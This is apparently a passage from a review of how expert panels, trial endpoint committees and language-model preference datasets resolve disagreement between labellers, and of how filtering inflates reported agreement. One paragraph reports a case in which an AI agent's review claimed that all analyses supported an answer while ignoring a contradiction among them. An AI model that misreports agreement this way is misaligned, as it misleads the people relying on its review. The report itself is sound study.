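Labels from a single panel don't show whether different specialists would have reached the same ones through discussion. Duggan and colleagues tested this with parallel panels, two separate groups that adjudicate the same items. They divided nine radiologists into groups of four and five, and three from each group read each of 1,100 chest X-rays from hospitals in India. The researchers had chosen the X-rays so that nearly half were probably abnormal.

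The six radiologists first read each X-ray independently. Each panel of three then discussed its disagreements anonymously in writing for up to two rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority decided. The table shows how well labels from one panel matched those from the other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. The first column of figures compares one reader from each panel, and the others compare the full panels.

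| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Any reader's finding counts | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lung) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

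Voting improved agreement for every finding. Discussion clearly improved on the vote for only two of the six, oedema and fractures. The study's abstract lists pneumothorax among the findings that benefited from discussion, but its alpha was 0.51 both before and after. The changes for opacity and enlarged hearts are too small to mean much.

The main difficulty with fractures is detecting them. A radiologist can overlook a thin crack in a rib but accept it at once when a colleague points it out, and nearly every disputed fracture in the first panel was finally labeled "present". But the researchers could have gotten the same benefit without discussion by counting a fracture as present if any of the three readers reported one. That rule gave an alpha of 0.75.

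The any-reader rule is dangerous when false alarms are common. If three readers each miss 30% of fractures independently, the rule will miss only 2.7%. But if each reader also independently sees a fracture in 5% of healthy patients, the rule will wrongly flag about 14% of them. For opacities, where the readers mostly disagreed about how to classify what they saw, the rule did worse than a majority vote and no better than a single reader.

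The radiologists disagreed about oedema mainly because they applied different thresholds. They could all see slightly prominent vessels in the lungs but differed on whether these amounted to disease. Discussion helped with this finding, but the any-reader rule did not. Duggan and colleagues recommend agreeing on explicit thresholds for such findings and then using panel consensus.

Agreement on nodules dropped partly because of how uncertain answers were scored. Radiologists could answer "hedge" if they were unsure about a nodule, and the researchers counted a hedge as "present". The second panel hedged more often than the first, so doubt in one panel appeared as disagreement between the two. Duggan and colleagues suggest that nodules may require a different kind of scan.

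Some problems with chatbot answers resemble fractures, in that one rater can spot what the others missed. If one rater notices that an answer gives the wrong date for a football final, the others can check the date in seconds, whereas a two-to-one vote for the wrong answer would discard that observation. Disagreement over whether an answer is too long is more like disagreement over oedema, because all the raters can see the length but differ on how much is too much.

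### Why agreement after discussion proves little

Two rounds of discussion within each panel settled 88% of disagreements. This figure alone is almost no evidence of the labels' quality, because panels discuss cases until they agree. If three people settled every dispute by adopting the view of whoever spoke first, they would agree perfectly, but their labels would be no better than one person's.

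Having a second panel label the same items would reveal them. Suppose there are two possible labels and each rater independently mislabels 16% of items, as in the earlier examples. Two panels that each adopt the label of one randomly chosen member will match on 73% of items, as often as two single raters would. Voting raises that to 87%. Discussion makes labels more repeatable than voting only if two panels that discuss the items match on more than 87%.

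The X-ray panels passed the first of these tests for all six findings. They agreed more after discussion than single readers did, so they cannot have been merely following a random member. They clearly passed the second test only for oedema and fractures.

The panels' labels still differed a lot after discussion. For every finding except fractures, the second panel labeled between 25 and 66 more X-rays positive than the first did. In one case, each panel discussed a possible pneumothorax, and they settled on opposite answers. Discussion can give a panel's members a common threshold without bringing it any closer to another panel's.

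Retinal panels have done much better. *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019) compared panels of specialists who met in person with others who worked remotely and at different times. The kappa between the in-person grades and those of four remote panels ranged from 0.92 to 0.96. Two of the remote panels used a rubric that split the grade into separate features of the disease, and they agreed in fewer rounds than the two that graded severity alone. The rubric did not clearly make the labels more repeatable, since one of the panels using it had the highest kappa and the other had the lowest.

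The retinal panels probably agreed better than the X-ray panels partly because a written scale links each grade of retinopathy to visible signs. The mix of cases and the choice of agreement coefficient may also explain part of the difference, so the figures are not directly comparable.

Bertens and colleagues suggest an easier check: give a panel some of its old cases again without showing its earlier answers. Like retesting a single rater, this reveals unstable decisions but not an unusual threshold. Only seven of the 81 studies they reviewed had measured how repeatable a group's decisions were.

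For preference data, a second panel could label a random sample instead of the whole dataset. If the two panels matched on 87% of 200 pairs, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 82% to 92%, which would exclude the 73% expected from single raters. If the panels were each unanimous but often chose different answers, the developer would know that the label depended on who was on the panel.

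Comparing parallel panels can't reveal a mistake that both make. Duggan and colleagues had no cross-sectional scans to check the X-rays against, so their figures measure repeatability but not accuracy.

### Does discussion produce conformity?

The most common objection to panels is that people give in to the majority or to a confident colleague instead of changing their minds for good reasons. Kahan and colleagues showed in simulations that this could cancel the benefit of discussion.

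The dementia panel of Handels and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that arguments alone produced the agreement. Average agreement on the final diagnoses rose from 52% before the meeting to 94% after it, while the experts' confidence stayed at 85%. If the arguments had been decisive, we might expect the experts to become more certain. One expert thought the members had contributed unequally to the discussion, although none felt unable to speak. Some of the rise may not reflect persuasion at all, because the researchers counted a diagnosis of mixed Alzheimer's and vascular disease as agreeing with either disease alone. With only 11 patients and three experts, the study shows that such a panel is feasible but can't settle whether it is accurate.

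Conformity with the majority cannot explain all the final grades for the retinal photographs, because 113 of them differed from the majority vote. Deference to one specialist is harder to rule out. One specialist's initial grades had a weighted kappa of 0.91 with the final grades, compared with 0.80 and 0.82 for the other two. These figures would be the same whether that specialist was the most careful of the three or the most persuasive.

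In the X-ray study, a dissenter sometimes persuaded the others with evidence. In one case, two radiologists had called a heart normal, and the third convinced them otherwise by measuring its width against the width of the chest. Discussion ought to work this way, because anyone can repeat a measurement, while the others have no way to check an appeal to experience.

Duggan and colleagues took precautions that other panels can copy. The radiologists gave their first labels alone, so nobody could influence them before they had formed a view. Their names were hidden, which made it harder to defer to a senior colleague, and they commented in a random order that changed each round. Independent first labels also let researchers see who changed their mind and how often the same person prevailed. Yet of the 81 studies that Bertens and colleagues reviewed, only 24 reported that panel members first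 assessed patients individually, and 46 did not report whether they did.

The evidence for anonymity itself is indirect. Ali and colleagues found that remote panels reached nearly the same grades as specialists who met in person, which suggests that social pressure had not distorted many of the in-person grades. But the remote panels differed from the in-person panel in several ways, and a forceful written comment can also sway people. A direct test would randomly assign raters to named or anonymous versions of the same discussion.

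Recording the reasons can expose superficial agreement. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes three AI agents that answered a question about an asymmetrical skull. Two took a sign to mean that a bone had rotated to the right and the third took it to mean left, but all three chose the same answer. One agent's review then stated that all the analyses supported that answer and ignored the contradiction. These were AI systems, so we can't infer from this case how often this happens among doctors. But if a panel records only its final labels, nobody can detect such a contradiction from its records.

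### The case for a senior arbiter

Letting a senior expert decide avoids group pressure and takes less of everyone's time. But it assumes that the expert is more reliable than the people they overrule.

Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) questioned this assumption in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*. Eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital each graded how ill a patient was in the same 60 cases, on a five-point scale, using six measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. Their agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.383. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's grades and applied the models to 2,600 records from elsewhere, half from patients who left intensive care alive within the hour and half from patients who died within it. The models also agreed poorly, with an average kappa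 of 0.255.

Sylolypavan and colleagues conclude that there may not always be a "super expert" in such settings. They could not test this directly because the grades were anonymous and they did not know who was most senior. Instead, they measured how well a model could learn to predict each consultant's own grades and checked whether models trained on the more predictable grades did better on the new records. The correlation was 0.51, which they considered weak. With five hours of readings per patient, it was 0.64 or −0.51, depending on where they drew the cut-offs.

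With 11 consultants, correlations like these could easily be due to chance. Predictability is also a poor measure of expertise, since a consultant can be consistently wrong.

They also compared two ways of voting. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants scored 0.254 on the new records, while one trained on the votes of only the most predictable consultants scored 0.438. This suggests that excluding erratic raters before taking a vote may help. However, the test gave a model credit only for assigning the mildest grade to patients about to leave and the most severe grade to those about to die. A vote among 11 people who disagree about where the extremes begin will tend to land in the middle, so this test may have put the vote of all 11 at a particular disadvantage.

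The retinal photographs provide better evidence about relying on one expert. Working alone, the three retina specialists each found between 74% and 82% of the moderate or worse cases that their panel later identified. Three less specialised ophthalmologists found 84% by majority vote. They also had more false alarms, 1.9% compared with less than 1% for each specialist, so they may have found more cases partly because they had a lower threshold, and not only because there were three of them. Still, the comparison was biased in the specialists' favour, because their own panel had set the standard.

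An arbiter who knows that a case is disputed may look more carefully than a specialist grading hundreds of photographs alone. But a project that relies on a single arbiter should have a second senior expert independently decide a sample of the same disputes. If the two often disagree, the final labels depend on who arbitrates.

### Reusing the arguments

Unlike a vote, which records only numbers, a written discussion also records reasons that other raters can learn from. Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment*, tested whether these reasons help other raters. Three retina specialists had labelled 499 cases and disagreed on 170. They took turns reviewing each of these 170 cases and explaining their reasoning in writing, until they agreed unanimously or had made 15 reviews of the case between them.

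Ten less specialised eye-care professionals then labelled 36 of the disputed photographs and reviewed the ones they had got wrong. One group saw only the correct labels, and the other also read the specialists' comments. Those who read the comments strongly agreed that they understood the correct answer in 49% of the cases they reviewed, compared with 18% in the other group. They were not significantly more likely to agree with that answer, which is some evidence that they had not just deferred to the specialists.

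Both groups then labelled 36 new photographs that had divided the specialists for the same reasons. The group that had read the comments improved more on one of four diseases, a blocked retinal artery, where its accuracy rose from 83% to 93%, but showed no advantage on the other three. Testing four diseases at the usual 5% threshold for significance gives roughly a 19% chance of at least one such result by luck, so Schaekermann and colleagues have better evidence that the comments improved understanding than that they improved accuracy. Readers of the comments also became less confident and found the new cases harder, which may have been the right reaction to photographs that had divided three specialists.

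Discussion may be most valuable before the main labelling begins. For *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling* (2021), Freeman, Hammel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who worked on AI for medical images. One project manager had discovered too late that half the experts interpreted a question differently from the other half, which made at least half of the dataset useless. The teams learned to have a small group of trusted experts try the task first, discuss where they differed and rewrite the instructions.

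The wording of a question can set the threshold too. A clinical specialist told Freeman and colleagues that asking doctors how confident they were that a condition might be present added unpredictable noise. The specialist said it was better to ask whether they could rule the condition out if the aim was to miss as few cases as possible.

A preference project could likewise have a few raters discuss a hundred pairs and write down what they decide about length or tone before it collects independent labels from everyone else. The retina specialists discovered only during adjudication that their definitions were unclear. If they had found this out in a pilot, a plain vote might have come closer to their final grades.

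## Does adjudication change the results of clinical trials

In the retinal and X-ray studies, discussion changed many labels. But researchers often collect labels to estimate a single number, such as how much a drug lowers the risk of stroke, and that number can stay the same even when many labels change. Clinical trials provide the best evidence on this, because many keep the labels from before and after adjudication.

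In these trials, doctors at each hospital report events such as strokes. An endpoint committee of outside experts then reviews the patient's file, without knowing which treatment the patient received, and decides whether the event counts. Regulators in the US and Europe recommend such committees, partly to make labels consistent between hospitals.

### One trial with two sets of labels

The POINT trial tested whether adding the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel to aspirin would protect people who had just had a minor stroke or a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply. It enrolled 4,881 patients at 269 sites in ten countries. Half received clopidogrel and half a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The main outcome was a stroke from a blocked vessel, a heart attack or a death from a similar cause within 90 days.

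*Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process on the Results* (Farrant, Easton and colleagues, 2019) describes how the committee worked. A local doctor who suspected an event filled in a standard checklist, wrote a short summary and uploaded the patient's records. Software picked two experts at random from the relevant specialty to classify the event independently. If they disagreed, a third expert classified it, and if the third disagreed with both, the committee's chair decided. The committee reviewed 467 events, including cases of bleeding.

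| Main outcome | Local doctors | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an event, clopidogrel | 129 | 121 |
| Patients with an event, placebo | 170 | 160 |
| Hazard ratio (95% interval) | 0.76 (0.60–0.95) | 0.75 (0.59–0.95) |

The hazard ratio is the rate of events with clopidogrel divided by the rate with placebo, so 0.75 means the rate was 25% lower with clopidogrel. The committee and the local doctors disagreed on about 9% of these events. But the committee, which was stricter, counted about 6% fewer events in each group, so the ratio hardly changed.

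The local doctors and the committee agreed less often about major bleeding (77.5%), though both sets of labels showed that clopidogrel more than doubled its rate. They agreed on only 58% of deaths from blocked vessels. There were very few of these deaths, and the local doctors' form had no box for them. Adding one would have been much cheaper than sending the deaths to a committee.

### Comparisons across many trials

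Reviewers have pooled such comparisons by dividing the treatment effect from one set of labels by the effect from the other. A ratio of 1 means that adjudication made no difference on average. The broadest review, Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (2016), covers 275,078 patients in many fields of medicine. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* (Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery, 2022) reviews 12 studies of adjudication, one of which pooled stroke trials in this way. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (Funada, Luo and colleagues, 2023) examines trials in which doctors and patients knew who was receiving which treatment.

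| Review | Reports or trials | Ratio (95% interval) | Who saw a larger benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane, subjective events | 47 | 1.00 (0.97–1.04) | Neither |
| Godolphin and colleagues, strokes and related events | 14 | 1.02 (0.95–1.10) | No clear difference |
| Funada and colleagues, time until the cancer grew or the patient died | 92 | 0.95 (0.91–0.98) | Local doctors, by about 5% |
| Funada and colleagues, tumour shrinkage | 74 | 1.00 (0.91–1.09) | Neither |

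Godolphin and colleagues found no stroke trial whose conclusion would have changed without adjudication. *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale* describes a later trial in which local and central raters gave different disability scores in 25.8% of cases. None of the three treatments had a clear effect under either set of scores.

These averages probably understate the effect of adjudication, because many trials never released both sets of labels. Another 74 stroke trials might have qualified for the pooled comparison but did not supply enough information. Among the cancer reports in which both kinds of assessor measured the time until the disease grew, only 62% gave both results. Funada and colleagues sent 121 emails asking for missing data and received enough information from one author. If sponsors are less willing to publish when the two sets of labels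 conflict, the published trials will show too much agreement.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Suppose a drug does nothing, and 100 of 1,000 patients have a stroke in each group, treated and control. If doctors who don't know who received the drug missed 10% of the strokes in each group, they would count 90 in both and correctly conclude that the drug has no effect. If the drug did work, random errors would make its effect harder to detect, as Kahan and colleagues calculated, but the errors would not favour either group.

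Now suppose the doctors know who received the drug and expect it to work. They miss 15% of the strokes in the treated group and 5% in the control group, so they count 85 and 95. A useless drug seems to prevent about a tenth of strokes. Enrolling more patients makes this mistake more convincing. With 1,000 patients in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance, but with 10,000 it would be statistically significant.

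Sjoquist, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes in the AGITG INTEGRATE*, simulated biased and random errors in small cancer trials. In one set of simulations, the true hazard ratio was 0.75. They dated cancer growth four weeks too late in 20% of treated patients and four weeks too early in 20% of placebo patients. The average hazard ratio fell to 0.60, which made the drug look much better than it was. When errors of the same size went in random directions, the chance of detecting the drug's effect fell only from 38% to 32%.

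Simulations of stroke trials gave a similar result. According to Godolphin and colleagues, errors that favoured one group could change a trial's result when they affected only about 2% to 6% of participants. Random errors had to affect more participants. A trial of 5,000 patients in which a fifth had an event would lose its significant result only if doctors misclassified 65% of the events, or about 13% of all participants.

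### How much does blinding achieve?

If errors that depend on the treatment are the main danger, hiding the treatment from the local doctors should remove most of the need for a committee. The Cochrane review is consistent with this, since the pooled ratio in the 35 trials with blinded local doctors was 1.00, with an interval from 0.96 to 1.04.

The evidence on unblinded assessors is less consistent. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* cites an analysis of subjective yes-or-no outcomes in which unblinded assessors' odds ratios were on average 36% more favourable to the treatment than blinded assessors'. The cancer trials showed a bias of only 5% on one outcome and none on the other. Selective publication and written rules for measuring tumours may each explain part of the gap. *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane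 Reviews* concludes that a lack of blinding can bias subjective outcomes, but that nobody can predict the size or direction of the bias.

Training assessors may help limit bias even without full blinding. In one stroke trial, a single trained assessor who was not formally blinded scored patients' disability by telephone. According to *Added Value of a Blinded Outcome Adjudication Committee in an Open-Label Randomized*, a blinded committee gave a different score in about 11% of cases, but the assessor's errors did not favour either treatment.

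None of these comparisons shows what would have happened without a committee. Local doctors usually knew that experts would check their reports, and Godolphin and colleagues suggest that this may have made them more careful. To measure this effect, researchers could tell a random half of the hospitals in a trial that nobody would review their reports, then have a committee review the reports from every hospital. An ethics board might object to the deception, which researchers could avoid by promising each hospital a different rate of checking and keeping to it.

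### What a committee costs

The best cost estimates come from Godolphin, Bath and colleagues, in *Cost-benefit of outcome adjudication in nine randomised stroke trials*. They counted experts' time and fees, file preparation, and website setup. The total ranged from £2,733 to £135,627 per trial.

Across all nine trials, adjudication cost about £486,000 for 5,174 events, or £94 per event. It changed 303 labels (6%), at about £1,600 per correction. Godolphin, Bath and colleagues report a higher average of £2,295 because they give equal weight to each of the seven trials that had any corrections. The time per review ranged from five minutes to two hours, so a preference project should not expect to pay £94 per pair. The cost estimates relied on questionnaires about trials up to 30 years old and on an assumed £40 of office work per event.

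The price per correction is also a poor measure of adjudication's value if the corrections don't change the trial's conclusion. Blinding costs money too, because someone has to make a convincing placebo, but many trials already include that expense.

### The case for committees, and their own errors

Committees are most justified when doctors know which treatment a patient received and the outcome requires judgment. In a trial of a blood-pressure treatment after stroke, local doctors and adjudicators agreed only 54% of the time on how likely the treatment was to have caused a patient's complication. *Comparison of Investigator-Reported and Clinical Event Committee–Adjudicated Outcome Events in GLASSY* (2021) supports using committees for events that are hard to classify, such as types of heart attack, especially in unblinded trials. Funada and colleagues recommend keeping central reviewers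 in unblinded cancer trials until researchers can rule out selective publication.

Even a blinded committee may not remove bias if unblinded doctors choose which events it reviews, because it cannot add back the events they leave out. One remedy, described in *Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not affect trial's safety results*, is to have software search the records for warning signs and send any cases it finds to the committee as well.

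Committees can also reject real events. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* (Wandel, Desai and colleagues, 2024) analysed seven blinded trials in which committees rejected 12% to 38% of the hospital stays that local doctors had attributed to heart failure. In the largest heart-failure trial, patients with a rejected stay later died at a rate of 16.6 per 100 patient-years, compared with 17.1 after a confirmed stay and 6.4 for patients with neither. This doesn't prove that the rejected stays were due to heart failure, since any hospital stay can be a bad sign. But in PARAGON-HF, another of the trials, nearly 92% of the rejections were for missing paperwork. Its result narrowly missed significance with the committee's labels but would have been significant with the local doctors' labels.

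In PLATO, which compared the anti-clotting drug ticagrelor with clopidogrel in 18,624 patients, ticagrelor's benefit in preventing heart attacks was statistically significant only with the adjudication committee's labels. The committee used blood tests to look for heart attacks that local doctors had not reported. *Ticagrelor effects on myocardial infarction and the impact of event adjudication* reports a hazard ratio for heart attacks of 0.84 with the committee's labels and 0.88 with the local labels, which was not quite significant. The two estimates are close, but the committee raised the heart attack count by 5% in the ticagrelor group and 11% in the clopidogrel group.

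That imbalance could be genuine if ticagrelor prevents small heart attacks that doctors tend to miss, or it could arise if committee members could tell which drug each patient had received. Serebruany, Ziai and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results*, argue that adjudication inflated the benefit, but some of their confidence intervals do not contain the corresponding estimates, so their figures are unreliable. A 2024 journal investigation, summarised in BMJ Group's *Investigation raises new concerns over landmark trial for top selling anti-platelet drug*, also raised the possibility of unblinding. The drug's manufacturer said it had nothing to add to the statement it issued after the US Department of Justice investigated the trial. The department closed that investigation in 2014 without further action, The Hospitalist reports.

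### Blinding for preference data

Comparing two chatbots by their win rates is much like running a clinical trial. The models correspond to the two treatments, and a rater's choice corresponds to a doctor's report. Hiding the models' names and randomising the order of their answers blinds the rater at almost no cost.

Suppose a new model gives the better answer on 60% of prompts, but on a random 20% of pairs raters pick whichever answer comes first. If the new model's answer always comes first, its measured win rate will be 0.8 × 60% + 20% = 68%. If the order is random, it will be 0.8 × 60% + 10% = 58%. Randomising the order turns an error that favoured one model into a random error, but it does not make the raters more careful.

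Blinding can fail if a treatment has recognisable effects. Sjoquist and colleagues worried that doctors would recognise their cancer drug by side effects such as a rash. Raters may similarly recognise a model by its style, and even those who don't may favour it because they like long or flattering answers. A developer can't remove an answer's length the way trial staff can remove a drug's name from a file, because the length is part of what the rater is judging.

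Adding raters does not remove a bias they share. Suppose two models are equally useful, but raters choose the one with longer answers 60% of the time. After 100 pairs, the 95% interval for its win rate would run from about 50% to 70%, and the developer might still suspect a tie. After 10,000 pairs, it would run from about 59% to 61%, and the developer would be wrongly confident that this model is more useful. A majority vote would strengthen the bias, and a committee with the same preference for longer answers would confirm the raters' choices.

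The trial results also concern averages. POINT's conclusion stayed the same despite disagreement about 9% of events because the changes were split almost evenly between the two groups. A developer who only wants to know which of two models is better can hope that label changes would balance out in the same way, and should probably pay for blinding and clear instructions before paying for a committee. Adjudication is easier to justify for a reward model's test set, where the accuracy of each label matters.

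Developers can check whether raters' errors favour one model by having blinded experts relabel a random sample of pairs. Suppose the raters chose the old model in 16% of the pairs where the experts preferred the new one, and the new model in 16% of the pairs where the experts preferred the old one. The raters' errors then favour neither model by the experts' standard. If the figures are 8% and 24%, either the raters lean towards the new model or the experts lean towards the old one, and the developer needs external verification to find out which.

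## What audits of preference datasets have found

Developers of preference data often release only the final labels. But some have reported how often their raters agreed, and a few researchers have examined the individual labels to find out why raters differed.

### Agreement in early datasets

The figures in the table below date from 2019 to 2023 and are mainly of historical interest. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people chose the best of four texts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people compared two summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced InstructGPT, people ranked chatbot answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early Anthropic dataset. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers judged helpfulness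 and safety. In *Llama 2* (2023), three raters compared finished models on about 4,000 prompts.

| Dataset | Who was compared | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-way choices, 2019 | Researchers with each other | 60% | 0.47 |
| Summaries, 2020 | Hired raters with each other | 72% | 0.44 |
| Summaries, 2020 | Researchers with each other | 73% | 0.46 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Raters who made the training data | 72.6% | 0.45 |
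| InstructGPT, 2022 | A separate group of raters | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Researchers with crowdworkers | About 63% | 0.26 |
| Safe RLHF, 2023 | Crowdworkers, one overall label | 61.7% | 0.23 |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Three raters per comparison | Gwet's AC1/2 | Not convertible |

The last column assumes chance agreement of 25% for four choices and 50% for two, with no ties.

Low skill doesn't seem to explain these figures. The researchers who designed the summary task agreed with each other no more often than the people they hired. At OpenAI, the separate group of raters agreed with each other slightly more often than the training raters did, despite not having taken the screening test that the training raters had passed. Difficulty mattered more, with agreement between researchers ranging from about 65% on the hardest pairs of summaries to about 80% on the easiest. Agreement reached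 95% on pairs the researchers had discussed, but agreement after discussion is weak evidence of quality.

The wording of the question also affected agreement. In *Safe RLHF*, agreement rose from 61.7% to 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety when crowdworkers judged the two separately. When raters give a single overall label, they have to weigh safety against helpfulness, and they can do so differently even if they see the same strengths and weaknesses.

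The summary data also allows a rough test of whether raters make the same mistakes. One rater matched a researcher 72% of the time, and a majority of three matched 77%. Based on the agreement rates in the table, the majority would have matched about 78% of the time if everyone's errors were independent. The vote achieved most of that gain, which suggests that the raters' errors were not strongly correlated. But the estimates are uncertain by several points, and the test would miss any bias that the raters shared with the researchers.

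### How filtering raises the published figure

More recent datasets often report much higher agreement, mostly because their developers calculate it after removing disagreements. NVIDIA's HelpSteer series shows how large the effect can be. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), three people scored the helpfulness of each answer from 0 to 4, and two more scored it if the first three scores differed by more than two points. Each answer had 3.41 raters on average, so about a fifth of the answers must have needed the extra pair.

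NVIDIA kept the three scores that agreed best for each item. Its labelling contractor also removed scores from raters who often disagreed with others, and NVIDIA dropped about 10% of the remaining items because their scores were still too far apart. Together they discarded about half of the scores collected. Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 and then to 0.791. Some of the first increase may be a real improvement, because the team also clarified its instructions.

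In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters compare the same answers directly on the scale from −3 to +3. The weighted kappa was 0.489 before filtering. It rose to 0.843 after they kept only the three closest scores for each pair and removed pairs on which these still differed by more than two points, and to 0.878 after they also removed pairs that averaged out to a tie. Wang and colleagues report 0.890 for the later HelpSteer3-Preference, also after filtering.

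A filter like this would produce high agreement even from random labels. Suppose three raters each pick one of the six scores by rolling a die. Of the 216 possible combinations, 60 have a spread of two points or less. Among those 60, weighted kappa is 0.83, or 0.76 if −1 and +1 count as one step apart instead of two points. With five raters, the filter would never remove a pair, because at least three of the five scores must fall on the same side of zero, and scores on the same side can't differ by more than two points.

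NVIDIA's raters were clearly not rolling dice, since a raw kappa of 0.489 is far above zero, but only the raw figure proves this.

HelpSteer3-Preference also seems to contain a threshold disagreement between two contractors. One contractor's raters handled general, scientific and coding prompts, and their scores clustered around −2 and +2, while the other's handled prompts in other languages, and their scores clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first contractor may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments, although the prompts also differed in difficulty.

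Other recent figures are closer to the early ones. In *HREF* (2024), which used four raters per pair, agreement was 67.0%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across types of task. In *RMB* (2024), agreement was 70% on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of image appeal, reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.373 when people compared two images and 0.306 when the researchers derived the comparisons from separate ratings. Comparing images improved agreement, but by much less than the results for plus disease suggested it might.

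### What raters disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four raters. For HelpSteer2, they obtained all the individual scores for about 12,000 pairs, including scores that NVIDIA had filtered out, and treated the answer a rater scored higher as that rater's choice. They called a pair split if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless every rater gave a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were split. Raw weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

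The researchers read 100 split pairs from each dataset and developed a list of ten causes of disagreement. Three of them then independently assigned causes to another 50 pairs from each dataset.

| Possible cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request has more than one reasonable interpretation | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
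| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because one pair can have several causes. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer has 356 words and the other has 53, and people could reasonably prefer either.

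Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes. Their evidence is indirect, because they read the answers and judged what might have divided the raters without asking them. If two answers differ in length and a careless rater clicks the wrong button, the pair will still look like a disagreement about length. The answers also can't show whether a rater misread a sentence. The three researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, with a kappa of about 0.59.

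The study shows that many split pairs offer a reasonable basis for disagreement, but it can't show how often raters disagreed for that reason. The split pairs with factual errors are the best candidates for correction because someone can check the facts.

### How models treat split pairs

Reward models in this study scored one answer above the other by about as much when raters disagreed as when they agreed. One model trained on HelpSteer2 predicted scores on a scale from 1 to 5. The average gap between its scores for the two answers was 1.57 when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. When some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, the gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for a clear winner than to the gap for a tie.

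Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict the mean and variance of each answer's score. They trained it on how many raters chose each option, so a pair with strong votes on both sides could lead it to predict a larger variance. On MultiPref, this model predicted individual choices about as accurately as a standard one (66.4% compared with 66.3%) and was better at recognising strongly split pairs (an AUC of 0.615 compared with 0.458). But random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, so a developer couldn't rely on this model to decide which pairs need more raters.

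AI judges, language models that compare other models' answers, had a similar problem. In MultiPref, the judge chose a winner for 73.1% of the pairs on which people agreed and 73.8% of the pairs on which they were split. When one answer complied with a disputed request and the other refused, the judge preferred the one that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. It also tended to prefer refusals that suggested seeking professional help to those that only said the model couldn't comply.

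An AI judge can penalise a developer for a deliberate and defensible policy. Zhang and colleagues looked at the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test that uses AI judges. In 21 of them, some models complied and others did not, and the judge preferred compliance every time. In six others, a model asked the user to clarify an unclear request, and the judge preferred a different response in five. The researchers recommend removing divisive prompts from general tests of ability. That seems sensible for a ranking, but developers still need to test how their models handle such prompts.

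### Do raters agree with themselves?

None of these figures show whether raters would repeat their choices, which would help distinguish random slips from stable opinions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest. Participants asked their own questions and compared an answer that used their personal information with one that did not. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 51 times, or 68%.

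These people were judging answers to their own questions, so they didn't have to guess what the user wanted. If ties had not been allowed, 68% would correspond to a slip rate of 20% in the model from the section on kappa. Slips alone could then explain all the disagreement in the summary data. But the 95% interval runs from about 57% to 79%, and it should be wider because the labels came from only ten people.

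The result overstates how often participants reversed their preferences. All 75 pairs had a preferred answer the first time, and choosing "about the same" the second time counted as inconsistent. In the main dataset, participants called 18% of pairs a tie. If they did so equally often in the retest, about 14 of the 24 changes were moves to a tie and only about ten were reversals. The researchers had also selected pairs whose responses differed greatly in how they used personal information, so the figure may not apply to ordinary preference data.

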